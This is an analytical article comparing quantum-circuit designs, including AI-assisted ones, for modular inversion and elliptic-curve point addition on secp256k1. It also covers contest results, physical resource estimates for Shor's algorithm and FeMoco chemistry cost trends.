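According to 林, Claude's circuits recover only the branches that take few gates to work out and store the others in a record. The best division depends on how many gates a recovery takes and how many qubits it frees.

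Suppose a circuit without any record uses 700 qubits, and 2 million Toffoli gates before any recovery. Of its 533 branch choices, 300 can be recovered with 200 Toffoli gates each, while the other 233 take 10,000 each. A stored choice takes one qubit. (All these figures except the 533 are invented.)

| Choices stored | Toffoli count | Peak qubit count | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 533 | 2,000,000 | 1,233 | 2.47 billion |
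| The 233 expensive ones | 2,060,000 | 933 | 1.92 billion |
| None | 4,390,000 | 700 | 3.07 billion |

Recovering the choices that take few gates to recover saves 300 qubits and adds only 3% more gates. Recovering the rest saves another 233 qubits but more than doubles the gate count. The design that recovers only the first group does best on a combined measure of qubits and gates, but each of the three designs could be the best for some machine. For example, a machine with 800 logical qubits could run only the design that recovers every choice.

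None of the three designs uses both fewer gates and fewer qubits than another, so all three lie on the Pareto frontier. Moving a few more choices into or out of the record gives further designs in between. The team therefore reports several trade-offs for this task, all based on one mathematical idea.

The number of choices that take more space to record would vary from one input to another, but the circuit needs a record of fixed length. A designer could make the record long enough for every input or let the rare inputs that overflow it fail. Claude took the second approach for exceptional values in the decoder.

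### Which version takes 590 steps?

The number of steps depends on the starting value of δ. Bernstein and colleagues give proven limits for two versions, for numbers of up to b bits:

| Starting δ | Steps that are always enough | For b = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (49b + 80)/17, rounded down | 742 |
| ½ | (9437b + 1)/4096, rounded up | 590 |

The limit of 590 in Claude's Lean proof matches the second row, so the circuit appears to use the version that starts at ½ rather than the original 2019 version.

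Bernstein and colleagues describe how this version can emerge from testing software. One way to judge a test is to introduce deliberate errors and see whether the test catches them. They found that a program still passed after three changes made together, which replaced δ > 0 with δ ≥ 0, replaced 1 − δ with −δ and started δ at 0. The modified method was correct and could finish in somewhat fewer steps. Adding ½ to δ throughout turns it back into the ordinary divstep rule with a starting value of ½.

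The two versions differ in how soon they can swap again. If δ is 1, a swap changes it to 0, so the next odd g leads to an add. If δ is ½, a swap leaves it at ½, and another swap can follow immediately. For 5 modulo 7, the half-start version makes six swaps in a row, with g going through 5, −1, −3, −1, 1, 1 and 0. The one-bit test for swaps also works in the half-start version, because it doesn't depend on δ. The check that guarantees a halve applies there when δ is at least 3/2.

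How divsteps compares with Kaliski's method, which needs 512 rounds at this size, depends on the version. With a limit of 742, divsteps would need 45% more rounds, which could cancel much of the benefit of its simpler steps. It would need 15% more with a limit of 590, and only 4% more with Claude's 533 steps.

The 590-step limit was already known. A February 2026 paper by Bernstein and colleagues includes a proof of the general formula, and they checked that proof with HOL Light, a proof checker similar to Lean. The more original part of Claude's Lean proof is therefore probably the mathematics of branch recovery.

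### Stopping at 533

Stopping after 533 steps saves 57 steps on every run and any qubits needed to record them. The failure budget allows for inputs that need more than 533 steps.

The same is true modulo 7. In the half-start version, the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 take five steps, while 5 and 6 take six. The general formula gives a limit of seven steps. A circuit that stopped after five steps would leave g at 1 for the input 5 and at −1 for the input 6.

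In both of these cases, f has already reached 1 or −1, so v gives the right inverse even though g isn't 0. With larger numbers, f may still have some other value when the circuit stops. Then v isn't the inverse, and the point addition continues with the wrong slope.

The saving is possible because sampled tests indicate that 533 steps are enough for all but a very small share of 256-bit inputs. The same approach would not work for a circuit modulo 7, where stopping one step early would affect two of the six inputs.

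### How new is the architecture?

Gu and colleagues claim a new reversible architecture for inversion modulo a prime. They describe divsteps as "previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic" and say the new design makes the method viable. This is a narrower claim than saying they built the first reversible divsteps circuit.

Reversible divsteps circuits already existed for arithmetic in binary fields, whose elements are polynomials with coefficients of 0 and 1. *New Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Binary Elliptic Curves* (2023) uses divsteps for inversion in these fields and improves on a quantum circuit from 2020. For polynomials of degree below d, the method takes exactly 2d − 1 steps. Google's DQI team considered a divsteps design for its decoder, which also works with polynomials.

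Integers are harder to handle than polynomials. A polynomial's size is its degree, and δ can exactly track the difference between the known bounds on two degrees. For integers, Bernstein and colleagues describe δ as only a rough estimate of the difference in size. Adding integers also produces carries, which don't occur in binary fields. A circuit for polynomials therefore can't be used unchanged for a prime field.

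The word "divstep" also appears in earlier work on prime fields. In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits released *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1*, a set of circuits for the curve that Bitcoin uses. One circuit has a "reversible divstep state machine", and two others use what the company calls a divstep dialog. But the first is a version of the Proos–Zalka method, and the others reduce a pair of numbers with a binary greatest-common-divisor method and store a record of the steps. Trail of Bits seems to use "divstep" for a single step of such methods, rather than for Bernstein and Yang's rule.

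A small open-source project comes closer to contradicting a claim to be first, because by mid-2026 it had put a Bernstein–Yang inverse into a reversible point-addition circuit over the same prime field. This doesn't show whether the circuit was competitive, or whether it recovered any branches instead of storing them.

The general recipe for reversible computation can convert any classical method, including divsteps, into a reversible circuit if there are enough qubits to hold the intermediate values. The main difficulty was keeping that storage small without adding so many gates that a different method would be better.

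Recovering past choices from current numbers is also an older idea, since the coefficients in Euclid's algorithm can be used to recover its quotients. Claude's contribution was to find rules that do this for divsteps, where the coefficients have no convenient order, and to build a circuit around the branches for which the rules take little computation. The binary-field circuits and the Trail of Bits designs don't undermine the claim of novelty, but an earlier prime-field circuit that recovered divstep branches in the same way would.

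## What does the 17-fold reduction for elliptic curves compare?

The 17-fold reduction in Toffoli gates is for a complete point-addition circuit, not just the modular inversion inside it. It compares a compact version of Claude's design, which uses 4,006,673 gates and 935 qubits, to a July 2026 circuit that uses about 69 million gates and 835 qubits. The older circuit was designed mainly to save qubits. Several other circuits from 2026 use far fewer gates than either.

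### Adding two points

An elliptic curve over a prime p is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7 modulo p, plus one point that acts as zero. With a particular 256-bit prime, this equation defines secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures.

The curve y² = x³ + 3 modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. It has 13 points, including the zero point. One is (1, 2), because 2² and 1³ + 3 both equal 4.

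To add two points, draw the line through them, find the third place where it meets the curve, and change the sign of y there. If λ is the slope, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), the sum has coordinates

x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

For (1, 2) and (6, 3), the slope λ is 1/5. The inverse of 5 modulo 7 is 3, so λ = 3. Then x₃ = 9 − 1 − 6 = 2 and y₃ = 3 × (1 − 2) − 2 = −5, which is 2 modulo 7. The sum is (2, 2).

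The circuit replaces one of the two points with the sum, so it also has to clear the slope. It can do this because the slope also follows from the result:

λ = −(y₃ + y₁)/(x₃ − x₁).

In the example, this is −(2 + 2)/(2 − 1) = −4, which is again 3. But the second formula also contains a division, so each point addition runs the inversion circuit twice, once forwards and once in reverse. Long and colleagues credit this trick to Proos and Zalka, whose circuit for Euclid's algorithm dates from 2003.

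### How the attack uses point addition

Adding k copies of a point G together gives a point written kG. On the small curve, with G = (1, 2), 2G is (6, 3), 3G is (2, 2) and 7G is (5, 4). In elliptic-curve cryptography, k is the private key and P = kG is the public key. Computing P from k is easy, but for secp256k1 the best ordinary methods need about 2¹²⁸ operations to get k from P.

Shor's algorithm prepares a superposition of pairs (u, v) and computes uG + vP for each. Since P = kG, the result is (u + kv)G, so all pairs with the same u + kv lead to the same point. With k = 7, for example, the pairs (7, 0) and (0, 1) both give (5, 4). A Fourier transform turns this repeating pattern into two measured numbers, c and d, that satisfy

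d = kc modulo the number of points.

If a run on the small curve gives c = 2 and d = 1, then k is the inverse of 2 modulo 13, which is 7 because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. A practical version uses registers whose sizes are powers of two, so its measurements satisfy this rule only approximately. An ordinary computer then calculates candidates for k and checks them against P.

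Nearly all the work is in computing uG + vP. The simplest way is to go through the bits of u and v one at a time and add a fixed point whenever a bit is 1, which takes 512 additions for 256-bit numbers. Recent designs instead read 16 bits at once, look up the right multiple of G or P in a table of 65,536 precomputed points, and add it. This takes 32 additions, and shortcuts at the beginning and end reduce that to 28.

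With the table, the point to be added depends on u or v, so it is also in superposition. Some published point-addition circuits can add such a point, while others can only add a fixed, known point.

### The circuit with 835 qubits

The 17-fold reduction compares Claude's circuit with one from *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For an n-bit prime, the earlier circuit uses 3n + 6⌊log₂ n⌋ + 19 qubits, which is 835 for n = 256. The main term of its gate count is at most 1051n², or 68.9 million for n = 256. Some accounts of Claude's result give 838 qubits and about 70 million gates for this earlier circuit. With either pair of numbers, Claude's circuit uses about 17 times fewer gates and 12% more qubits.

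The low qubit count is possible partly because the remainders in Euclid's algorithm shrink as the coefficients grow. A remainder and a coefficient can therefore share one register, with a boundary that moves as the calculation proceeds. The boundary's position depends on the input, so a superposition of inputs contains many positions at once. To handle this, the circuit stores the lengths of the remainder and coefficient in small extra registers and uses arithmetic that works for any boundary position, which takes many additional gates.

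An earlier version of the work, *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026), needed 1,333 qubits. Much of the later saving comes from applying the measurement trick from the three-bit AND to a whole register of 256 qubits. After the circuit computes y/x, it no longer needs y, so it measures the register holding y in a way that reveals nothing about its value and uses the space to undo the inversion. It then recomputes y from x and y/x to repair the signs.

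Luo and colleagues list reducing the gate count as an open problem, so Claude's circuit is being compared with a design whose gate count had known room for improvement. Their inversion is also exact for every input, while Claude's circuit is allowed to fail on some. Allowing failures probably explains only a small part of the difference, since stopping the divsteps early removes less than 10% of the rounds.

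A low gate count had been hard to achieve with so few qubits. The previous record low for a complete attack was 1,098 qubits, from a design by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that avoids modular inversion. According to Luo and colleagues, that attack takes about 150 times as many Toffoli gates as theirs.

### Why there is no single improvement factor

A different baseline is the circuit in Schrottenloher (2026), *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which has 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million gates. Compared with that circuit, Claude's uses 35% fewer qubits but a little over twice as many gates.

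Of these three circuits, Luo and colleagues' has the fewest qubits, Schrottenloher's has the fewest gates, and Claude's is in between on both. All three would therefore lie on the Pareto frontier if they were the only known designs.

The 17-fold figure is so large because it compares Claude's circuit with the one at the low-qubit end of this frontier, where a few extra qubits can save many gates. Claude's circuit uses 100 more qubits than Luo and colleagues' and about 65 million fewer gates. Schrottenloher's uses another 511 qubits but removes only 2.1 million more gates. Almost any good design with slightly more qubits than the lowest-qubit design will therefore look impressive beside it, though building a circuit in that range still took a new architecture.

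The comparison on the combined measure of gates and qubits also depends on the baseline. Claude's figure is 15 times lower than Luo and colleagues' and 39% higher than Schrottenloher's, so quoting either comparison alone would be misleading. Gu and colleagues report several variants, so the 935-qubit circuit isn't necessarily the one that scored best in the search.

### Google's unpublished circuit and an open counterpart

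Schrottenloher was responding to two circuits that Babbush and colleagues at Google had announced in March 2026 but withheld. One has 1,175 qubits and about 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other has 1,425 qubits and about 2.1 million. The second has the lower product of qubits and Toffoli gates, 2.993 billion, which later projects have used as the score to beat.

The evidence for these numbers is Google's zero-knowledge proof. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the proof's test program runs a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stops with an error if any result is wrong, and counts the operations, the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates.

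About two months later, Schrottenloher published complete circuits with slightly more qubits and slightly fewer gates. Gamble and Roetteler (2026), at the quantum-computing company IonQ, have since adapted them for trapped-ion machines.

Schrottenloher's circuits store the choices made during inversion, while Claude's circuit recovers many of them. Schrottenloher's method first runs a simple version of Euclid's algorithm on two numbers and records each step. It then repeats those steps modulo p on another pair of numbers, which produces the quotient directly.

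The slope 1/5 modulo 7 shows how the circuit works. At each step, if v is odd, the circuit swaps u and v when u is larger, then subtracts u from v. It then halves v, whether v was odd or even at the start of the step.

| Step | Recorded action | u | v | First number in second pair | Second number in second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Swap, subtract, halve | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
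| 2 | Swap, subtract, halve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Halve | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Subtract, halve | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The second pair starts with 0 and the numerator, 1, and ends with the slope, 3. This works because the steps only add, subtract, swap and halve, so dividing the starting pair by 5 also divides the final pair by 5. Modulo 7, the steps turn (0, 5) into (1, 0), so they turn (0, 1) into (1/5, 0), which equals (3, 0).

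In the first phase, u and v shrink as the record grows, so the record can use the qubits they free. At its most compact, the record takes about 2.12n qubits. The second pair takes another 2n, which brings the total to about 4.12n. For a 256-bit prime, that is about 1,055 qubits, not counting smaller terms. Claude's circuit uses 935, about 120 fewer. A circuit that small needs either a much shorter record or a different method, and recovering choices from the current numbers is one way to shorten the record.

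### ECDSA.Fail

In late May 2026, the company Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail, a public contest on the same kind of circuit for people and AI agents. The contest is named after ECDSA, the signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Gidney, a co-author of Google's paper, wrote that a secp256k1 point-addition challenge was "being created as a direct consequence of our paper".

Anyone could enter a circuit. A program ran the same three checks as Claude's evaluator and scored entries in essentially the same way, using the average Toffoli count. Successful entries went onto a leaderboard with their source code, so other entrants could build on them straight away. In about eight weeks, more than 100 participants made over 400 successful submissions.

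The starting circuit had 2,715 qubits, almost three times as many as Claude's, and 3,960,753 gates, nearly as many as Claude's. By 26 July, the best entry had 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 gates. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates had fallen by 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, which is half the figure for Google's best circuit.

AI agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the detailed work. Participants often ran several agents in parallel, some looking for ideas and others writing or checking code. They kept notes on failed attempts so that later agents wouldn't repeat them. Long and colleagues found that people contributed most by choosing directions, noticing when a search was stuck and judging whether a better score reflected a real improvement. Participants sometimes told an agent to rebuild a whole component even though the score would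 get worse at first.

One of the most important ideas came from outside the contest. Google researchers had already used the record-and-replay method for polynomials, but no entrant's agent applied it to point addition until Schrottenloher's paper appeared in early June. Agents then quickly implemented and refined it. The paper came out only days after the contest began, when few people were taking part, so their agents' not using the method sooner is weak evidence that agents couldn't have made the connection themselves.

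One later improvement was to pack the record into fewer qubits. In the simple method above, each step has three possible actions, which would normally take two qubits to store. Five steps have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit into eight qubits instead of ten. Entrants used more elaborate encodings and simplified the arithmetic for secp256k1's prime.

After 26 July, an entrant found a way to avoid comparing two long numbers at each step. The resulting circuit has 1,321 qubits and 952,707 gates, which multiply to about 1.259 billion. It was the first in the contest with fewer than a million gates.

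The contest also ranked entries by low qubit count alone. The best entry had 825 qubits by 26 July and a later one had 813, both below Luo and colleagues' 835. An entry with a moderately low qubit count and few gates also competes with Claude's circuit. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a circuit with 893 qubits and a gate count within Google's published limit. Google's higher limit is about 2.7 million gates.

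### The designs side by side

The table lists the circuits in order of qubits. It leaves out the 825- and 813-qubit entries, which competed on qubits alone.

| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates per point addition | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | about 69 million | 57.5 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, October | 893 | at most about 2.7 million | at most about 2.4 billion |
| Claude, compact version | 935 | 4,006,673 | 3.7 billion |
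| ECDSA.Fail, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.5 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for table lookups | 1,162 | 1,684,161 | 2.0 billion |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | about 2.7 million | 3.2 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | about 2.4 million | 2.9 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, best later score | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.3 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | about 2.1 million | 3.0 billion |
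| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | about 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, starting circuit | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.8 billion |

On these counts alone, the frontier consists of Luo and colleagues' circuit and the contest entries with 893, 1,151 and 1,321 qubits. The contest's best July entry uses fewer qubits and fewer gates than all four circuits from Google and Schrottenloher. It needs 216 more qubits than Claude's, but its combined cost is 2.5 times lower.

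### Different tasks and counting rules

The circuits differ slightly in what they do. In the contest, an ordinary computer supplies one of the two points, so that point isn't in superposition and needs no qubits. The 28-addition version of Shor's algorithm instead needs a circuit that looks that point up in a table. Long and colleagues adapted their best July circuit to do this, which required 11 more qubits and about 30% more gates.

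The qubit increase is small because the circuit needs the looked-up coordinates only for simple additions and subtractions, when the large workspace for inversion is not in use. Most of the extra gates are probably for the lookups. The circuit uses the coordinates at three separate points, and each lookup takes about 65,536 Toffoli gates. Loading and clearing the coordinates with full lookups at each point would take six lookups, or about 393,000 gates, which is close to the actual increase of 385,000.

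Schrottenloher's counts leave out the lookups and the 16 qubits that select a table entry. Adding them to the version with fewer gates gives 1,462 qubits and about 2.06 million gates, and raises the product of the two from 2.7 to 3.0 billion. For Luo and colleagues' circuit, the website PostQuantum divides the 835 qubits into three 256-bit registers, one control qubit and 66 auxiliary qubits, and notes that their paper doesn't make clear whether this total covers all 16 selection qubits.

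The gate counts also follow different conventions. Google and the contest use averages, so a correction that runs half the time adds half its gates to the count. Luo and colleagues give an upper limit on the total.

The gate count also depends on the prime. The prime p for secp256k1 is slightly less than 2²⁵⁶, which makes it easy to reduce large numbers modulo p. Schrottenloher's circuits for an arbitrary prime need about 50% more gates than the ones for secp256k1.

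The designs also have to meet different standards of accuracy:

- **Luo and colleagues:** the inversion is exact for every valid input.
- **Claude:** at most 20 failures in 100,000 random tests.
- **Schrottenloher:** no failures in 10,000 random tests.
- **Google and ECDSA.Fail:** no failures in 9,024 tests chosen by a hash of the circuit file.

The last rule is less strict than it looks, because contest entrants could keep changing an otherwise unused 48-bit number in the file until the circuit passed. A circuit with the adapted July circuit's failure rate of 0.191% passes about once in 31 million attempts, and a 48-bit number has 281 trillion possible values.

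A very unreliable circuit can't get through this loophole. One with a failure rate of 1% has about a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing, far too small for any search to succeed. Long and colleagues also retested a selection of entries on the same 50,000 inputs and found that allowing for failures hardly changed the entries' scores. Meeting Claude's failure limit of 0.02% could still take some extra gates or qubits.

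### Does a contest entry beat Claude's circuit on both counts?

By the published counts, the 893-qubit circuit uses 42 fewer qubits and at least 1.3 million fewer gates than Claude's. Ivezic's article is dated 14 October, the day before the preprint, so Gu and colleagues could hardly have used the circuit as a baseline.

The 893-qubit design would probably keep its lead if it used table lookups instead of a fixed point. If the change added as many qubits as it did for the July circuit and increased the gate count by the same percentage, the design would have 904 qubits and at most 3.5 million gates. This is only a rough estimate, because a circuit with less workspace may have less room for the looked-up coordinates.

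Counting total gates instead of the average could make more difference. An average of 2.7 million would correspond to a total of 4 million if about two-thirds of the gates were in corrections that run half the time. A smaller share, combined with the effect of the lookups, could erase the lead in gates. A stricter accuracy requirement could also narrow the lead.

A direct test would run both circuits in the same program, with the same prime, the same way of supplying the second point and the same limit on failures. Until someone does that, the 893-qubit circuit is ahead on the published figures, and the 17-fold reduction holds only against Luo and colleagues' design. Calling that design the most compact earlier circuit also leaves out the contest's 825-qubit entry from July, though the contest's entries have the easier task of adding a known point.

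## What would these circuits cost on a real quantum computer?

Every count in these comparisons is a logical one. To work out what a circuit needs on a physical machine, an engineer also has to know:

- how many physical qubits each logical qubit takes
- how the machine makes the magic states that Toffoli gates use up
- how quickly its control system can decode error data
- which qubits can interact directly
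- how fast its operations are

The search's score includes none of these, which is one reason why the right score depends on the hardware.

### From logical qubits to physical ones

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Google researchers estimate that an attack with 1,200 logical qubits would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits, or about 400 physical qubits for each logical one. They assume that about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong and that each qubit connects to four neighbours on a flat chip, as in Google's existing processors.

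Longer connections allow more compact codes. Google's researchers say the total could fall to about 100,000 if each qubit had seven connections, some of them to distant qubits, but nobody has built a superconducting device like that.

Neutral-atom machines hold single atoms in laser beams and can move them, so distant qubits can interact. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a code that stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 atoms, or about 3.6 atoms per logical qubit. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) describes another recent code, which stores 195 logical qubits in 975 atoms. Five blocks of that code could hold the 935 logical qubits of Claude's compact point-addition circuit in 4,875 atoms. The evidence for both codes comes from simulations, and these figures leave out the extra atoms that check for errors and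 carry out gates.

The benefit of saving a logical qubit therefore varies greatly. Claude's circuit, including 16 extra qubits for selecting table entries, needs about 250 fewer logical qubits than Google's 1,200-qubit attack. That saves about 100,000 physical qubits if each logical qubit requires 400, but only about 900 if each requires 3.6.

### Decoding and magic states

After some measurements, the machine can't continue until its control system has decoded the error data and chosen the next operation. Google's estimate allows 10 microseconds for this and adds 50% for other delays, for a total of 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. A faster decoder would therefore shorten the computation.

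At that speed, the machine performs about 67,000 Toffoli gates per second. If each gate uses four T states, its factories must supply about 270,000 T states per second. Google's researchers estimate that making one T state takes 50,000 qubit-rounds, such as 500 qubits for 100 rounds of error correction.

With rounds of 1 microsecond, the factories would need about 13,000 physical qubits, a small part of a machine with half a million. With rounds of 100 microseconds, which is fast for atoms or ions, they would need 1.3 million to match that speed. A slow machine would probably have smaller factories and take longer to finish the computation.

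### Equal scores, different running times

Some gates have to wait for the results of others, while gates on separate qubits can run at the same time. The Toffoli depth is the number of layers of Toffoli gates that have to run one after another.

Suppose two circuits each use 1,000 logical qubits and a million Toffoli gates, so they have the same combined cost. In the first, every gate depends on the one before it, while the second can always run ten gates at once. If each layer of gates takes 15 microseconds, the first circuit takes 15 seconds and the second takes 1.5 seconds, provided the machine can make magic states ten times as fast for the second.

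The usual circuit for addition, for example, works out the carries in order, as people do on paper, which takes about 256 to 512 layers of Toffoli gates for 256-bit numbers. A carry-lookahead adder combines information about many carries at once and takes about 32 layers. It also needs extra workspace, so a search that minimises gates multiplied by qubits can reject it even when it is several times faster.

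Long and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their contest's score.

### A whole attack on an elliptic curve

As an illustration, suppose that someone used Claude's 935-qubit circuit in a complete attack on a 256-bit curve. Reading 16 bits at a time takes 32 point additions, but Schrottenloher explains that a table lookup can replace the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer the last three. The total for the remaining 28 is

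28 × 4,006,673 ≈ 112 million Toffoli gates.

The time this takes depends on the machine. On Google's superconducting design, a Toffoli gate takes 15 microseconds. In one of Cain and colleagues' designs, which runs the gates one at a time, each gate takes about 253 rounds of error checks. They assume a round lasts a millisecond, so a gate takes about a quarter of a second.

| Circuit | Toffoli gates in the attack | Superconducting machine | Neutral-atom machine |
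|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 90 million | 23 minutes | 264 days |
| Claude, compact version | 112 million | 28 minutes | 329 days |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.9 billion | 8 hours | about 15 years |

Claude's circuit uses fewer gates than Luo and colleagues' circuit. That is useful on the fast machine, and on the slow one it could determine whether the computation is worth running, since few people would wait 15 years for an answer. Claude's circuit is still slower than Google's on both machines.

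These times are rough estimates. If the 4.0 million gates don't include table lookups, the lookups would add about 5%. Cain and colleagues worked out their time per gate for Google's circuits, and Claude's circuits might move data around the machine more or less often. A recent neutral-atom experiment took several milliseconds per round, and at that speed the attack would take several times longer.

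A longer attack also needs better error correction. Running 112 million gates on the neutral-atom machine takes about 28 billion rounds. For a 90% chance of finishing without a logical error, the memory can fail at most once in about 270 billion rounds. Cain and colleagues' strongest memory code fails about once in 100 billion rounds when 0.1% of physical operations go wrong, so the hardware's error rate would have to be slightly below 0.1%.

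### How failures add up

The same illustration can include the failure budget. If each addition gives a wrong result for 0.02% of the superposition, the share that comes through all 28 correctly is about

0.9998²⁸ ≈ 99.44%.

The fidelity is about 98.9%, or 97.8% in the worst case, when every failure has the wrong sign. Hardware errors could easily do more damage, since Cain and colleagues' design allows a 10% chance that they spoil the run. An ordinary computer can check the recovered key, so the attacker can rerun the attack after a failure.

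The same failure rate would be far too high for some other algorithms. One chemistry calculation, described below, repeats a block of gates 10,162 times. If a subroutine gave wrong results for 0.02% of the superposition in each repetition, only about 13% would still be correct at the end. A subroutine reliable enough for one application may therefore need a stricter limit on failures, and more gates, in another.

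### Savings in one part of an algorithm

Shrinking a building block also reduces only the gates in that block, not those in the rest of the algorithm. If the block accounts for 80% of an algorithm's gates, a 12-fold reduction makes the whole algorithm only 3.75 times smaller, and even removing all of the block's gates would make the algorithm only five times smaller.

Qubits are counted differently, because the machine needs enough of them for the algorithm's most demanding moment. If a block's peak falls from 300 qubits to 150, but another part of the algorithm needs 280, the machine shrinks only from 300 to 280. Saving qubits in a block that never sets the algorithm's peak doesn't make the machine smaller.

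### How large are today's machines?

The published designs for attacking a 256-bit curve are larger than today's machines, which have hundreds to thousands of qubits:

| Design | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Google, superconducting | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, many gates at once | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, one gate at a time | 11,961 | 264 days |
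| Cain and colleagues, smallest | 9,739 | about 2.5 years |

(The last running time follows from the paper's formula for Google's 90-million-gate attack.)

The 10-day design is the least certain of the three neutral-atom designs. It uses carry-lookahead adders to run up to 130 Toffoli gates at once, and assumes the machine can perform many logical operations in parallel on densely packed codes. Cain and colleagues call the design's figures preliminary.

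Qubit counts alone can understate how far these machines are from being built. When Cain and colleagues published their estimates in March 2026, the largest error-corrected neutral-atom processor had up to 500 qubits. Another experiment had trapped 6,100 atoms but hadn't computed with them. The smallest design in the table needs about 20 times as many qubits as that processor had, and the 26,000-qubit design needs about 50 times as many. Either machine would also have to replace lost atoms and keep errors rare for days or years.

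### FeMoco

FeMoco is a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. According to *Quantum algorithms for scientific computing* (2023), almost a century of research has not explained how the reaction works. Calculating FeMoco's lowest energy has become a standard test for quantum chemistry algorithms.

Anthropic cites it as an example of how much better algorithms can help. The estimated number of Toffoli gates fell from about 50 trillion in 2017 to about 340 million, or by a factor of about 150,000. The number of logical qubits went the other way. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) gives 111 for the early method and 1,137 for a recent one, so the combined cost fell by a factor of about 14,000. (That paper counts T gates and puts the early method at around 10¹⁵ of them.)

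Most of the reduction came from changes to the overall method:

- The early method, Trotterization, imitated the behaviour of the electrons in a long series of small time steps. Qubitization replaced it with a more direct way of extracting energies.
- Tensor hypercontraction compressed the description of how the electrons interact.
- Spectral amplification took advantage of the fact that the calculation only needs the lowest energies.

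Estimates of the physical qubits and running time needed by the current methods still vary widely. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) cites an estimate of 2.7 hours on 3.2 million physical qubits for the version of FeMoco with 54 orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 23.6 hours on 6,808 qubits for the same version. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to flip between 0 and 1 very rarely, which leaves mainly one kind of error to correct. The different assumptions about hardware reduce the number of qubits about 470-fold but make the run nearly nine times as long.

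By contrast, recent improvements to individual circuits have had a modest effect. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* shortens the calculation for a larger version of FeMoco from 8.71 to 7.81 hours, mainly by using simpler adders.

The same paper compares two ways of improving a calculation for an easier test system:

| Method | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Running time |
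|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm | 139 | 11.5 billion | 1.13 million | 108 hours |
| Older algorithm, circuit optimized by a language model | 126 | 3.14 billion | 1.05 million | 29.4 hours |
| Newer algorithm | 463 | 39.9 million | 1.35 million | 19 minutes |

The language model made the older algorithm almost four times faster, but the newer algorithm was still about 90 times faster than the improved version. A large improvement to a circuit may have little practical value if a better algorithm doesn't use that circuit.

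The table also shows that the number of logical qubits can be a poor guide to the size of a machine. The newer algorithm uses more than three times as many logical qubits as the original, but only 19% more physical qubits. One likely reason is that the original runs much longer and so needs stronger error correction. The magic state factories also take up space no matter how few logical qubits the algorithm uses.

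Chemistry calculations may also need repeated runs, and better arithmetic can't reduce the number. The computer starts from an approximate state of the molecule, and *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) explains that the chance of success is, ideally, the squared overlap between this state and the true lowest-energy state. If the squared overlap is 25%, the calculation needs four runs on average.

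### Could useful machines arrive sooner?

Anthropic writes that, thanks to improvements like Claude's, "practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than previously anticipated". The general idea is sound, because an algorithm that needs a smaller machine can run earlier. Shirobokov and colleagues also say that the timeline depends as much on algorithms as on hardware.

Estimates for RSA, another widely used form of cryptography, support this too. Within a few years, the estimated number of superconducting qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from 20 million to one million. Schrottenloher attributes a factor of about four to better logical circuits and the remaining factor of about five to a better physical implementation.

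It is hard to say how much sooner a large enough quantum computer would be available for Claude's circuits than for earlier ones. In the attack on elliptic curves, if the number of physical qubits fell in proportion to the number of logical ones, replacing Google's 1,200-qubit circuit with Claude's would shrink the machine from 500,000 qubits to about 400,000. If the largest machines doubled in size every two years (an invented rate), the smaller machine would arrive about eight months earlier. That is short compared with the uncertainty in existing forecasts, such as one cited by Long and colleagues that puts the first such attack between 2027 and 2033.

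Even those eight months wouldn't all be due to Claude, since a contest entry had already reached 893 qubits. On a neutral-atom machine with densely packed codes, the saving in qubits would be smaller, and the extra gates would slow the attack.

Other building blocks could have a larger effect, because they improve more on earlier designs and nobody seems to have run a public contest on them. But to have that effect, each needs an application where it uses most of the resources. The decoder's main example is a contrived optimization problem. The new Gaussian circuit probably wouldn't help much with FeMoco, because the leading methods calculate the interactions between electrons on an ordinary computer and load the results from tables. It could matter more for simulations that have to evaluate Gaussians during the quantum computation.

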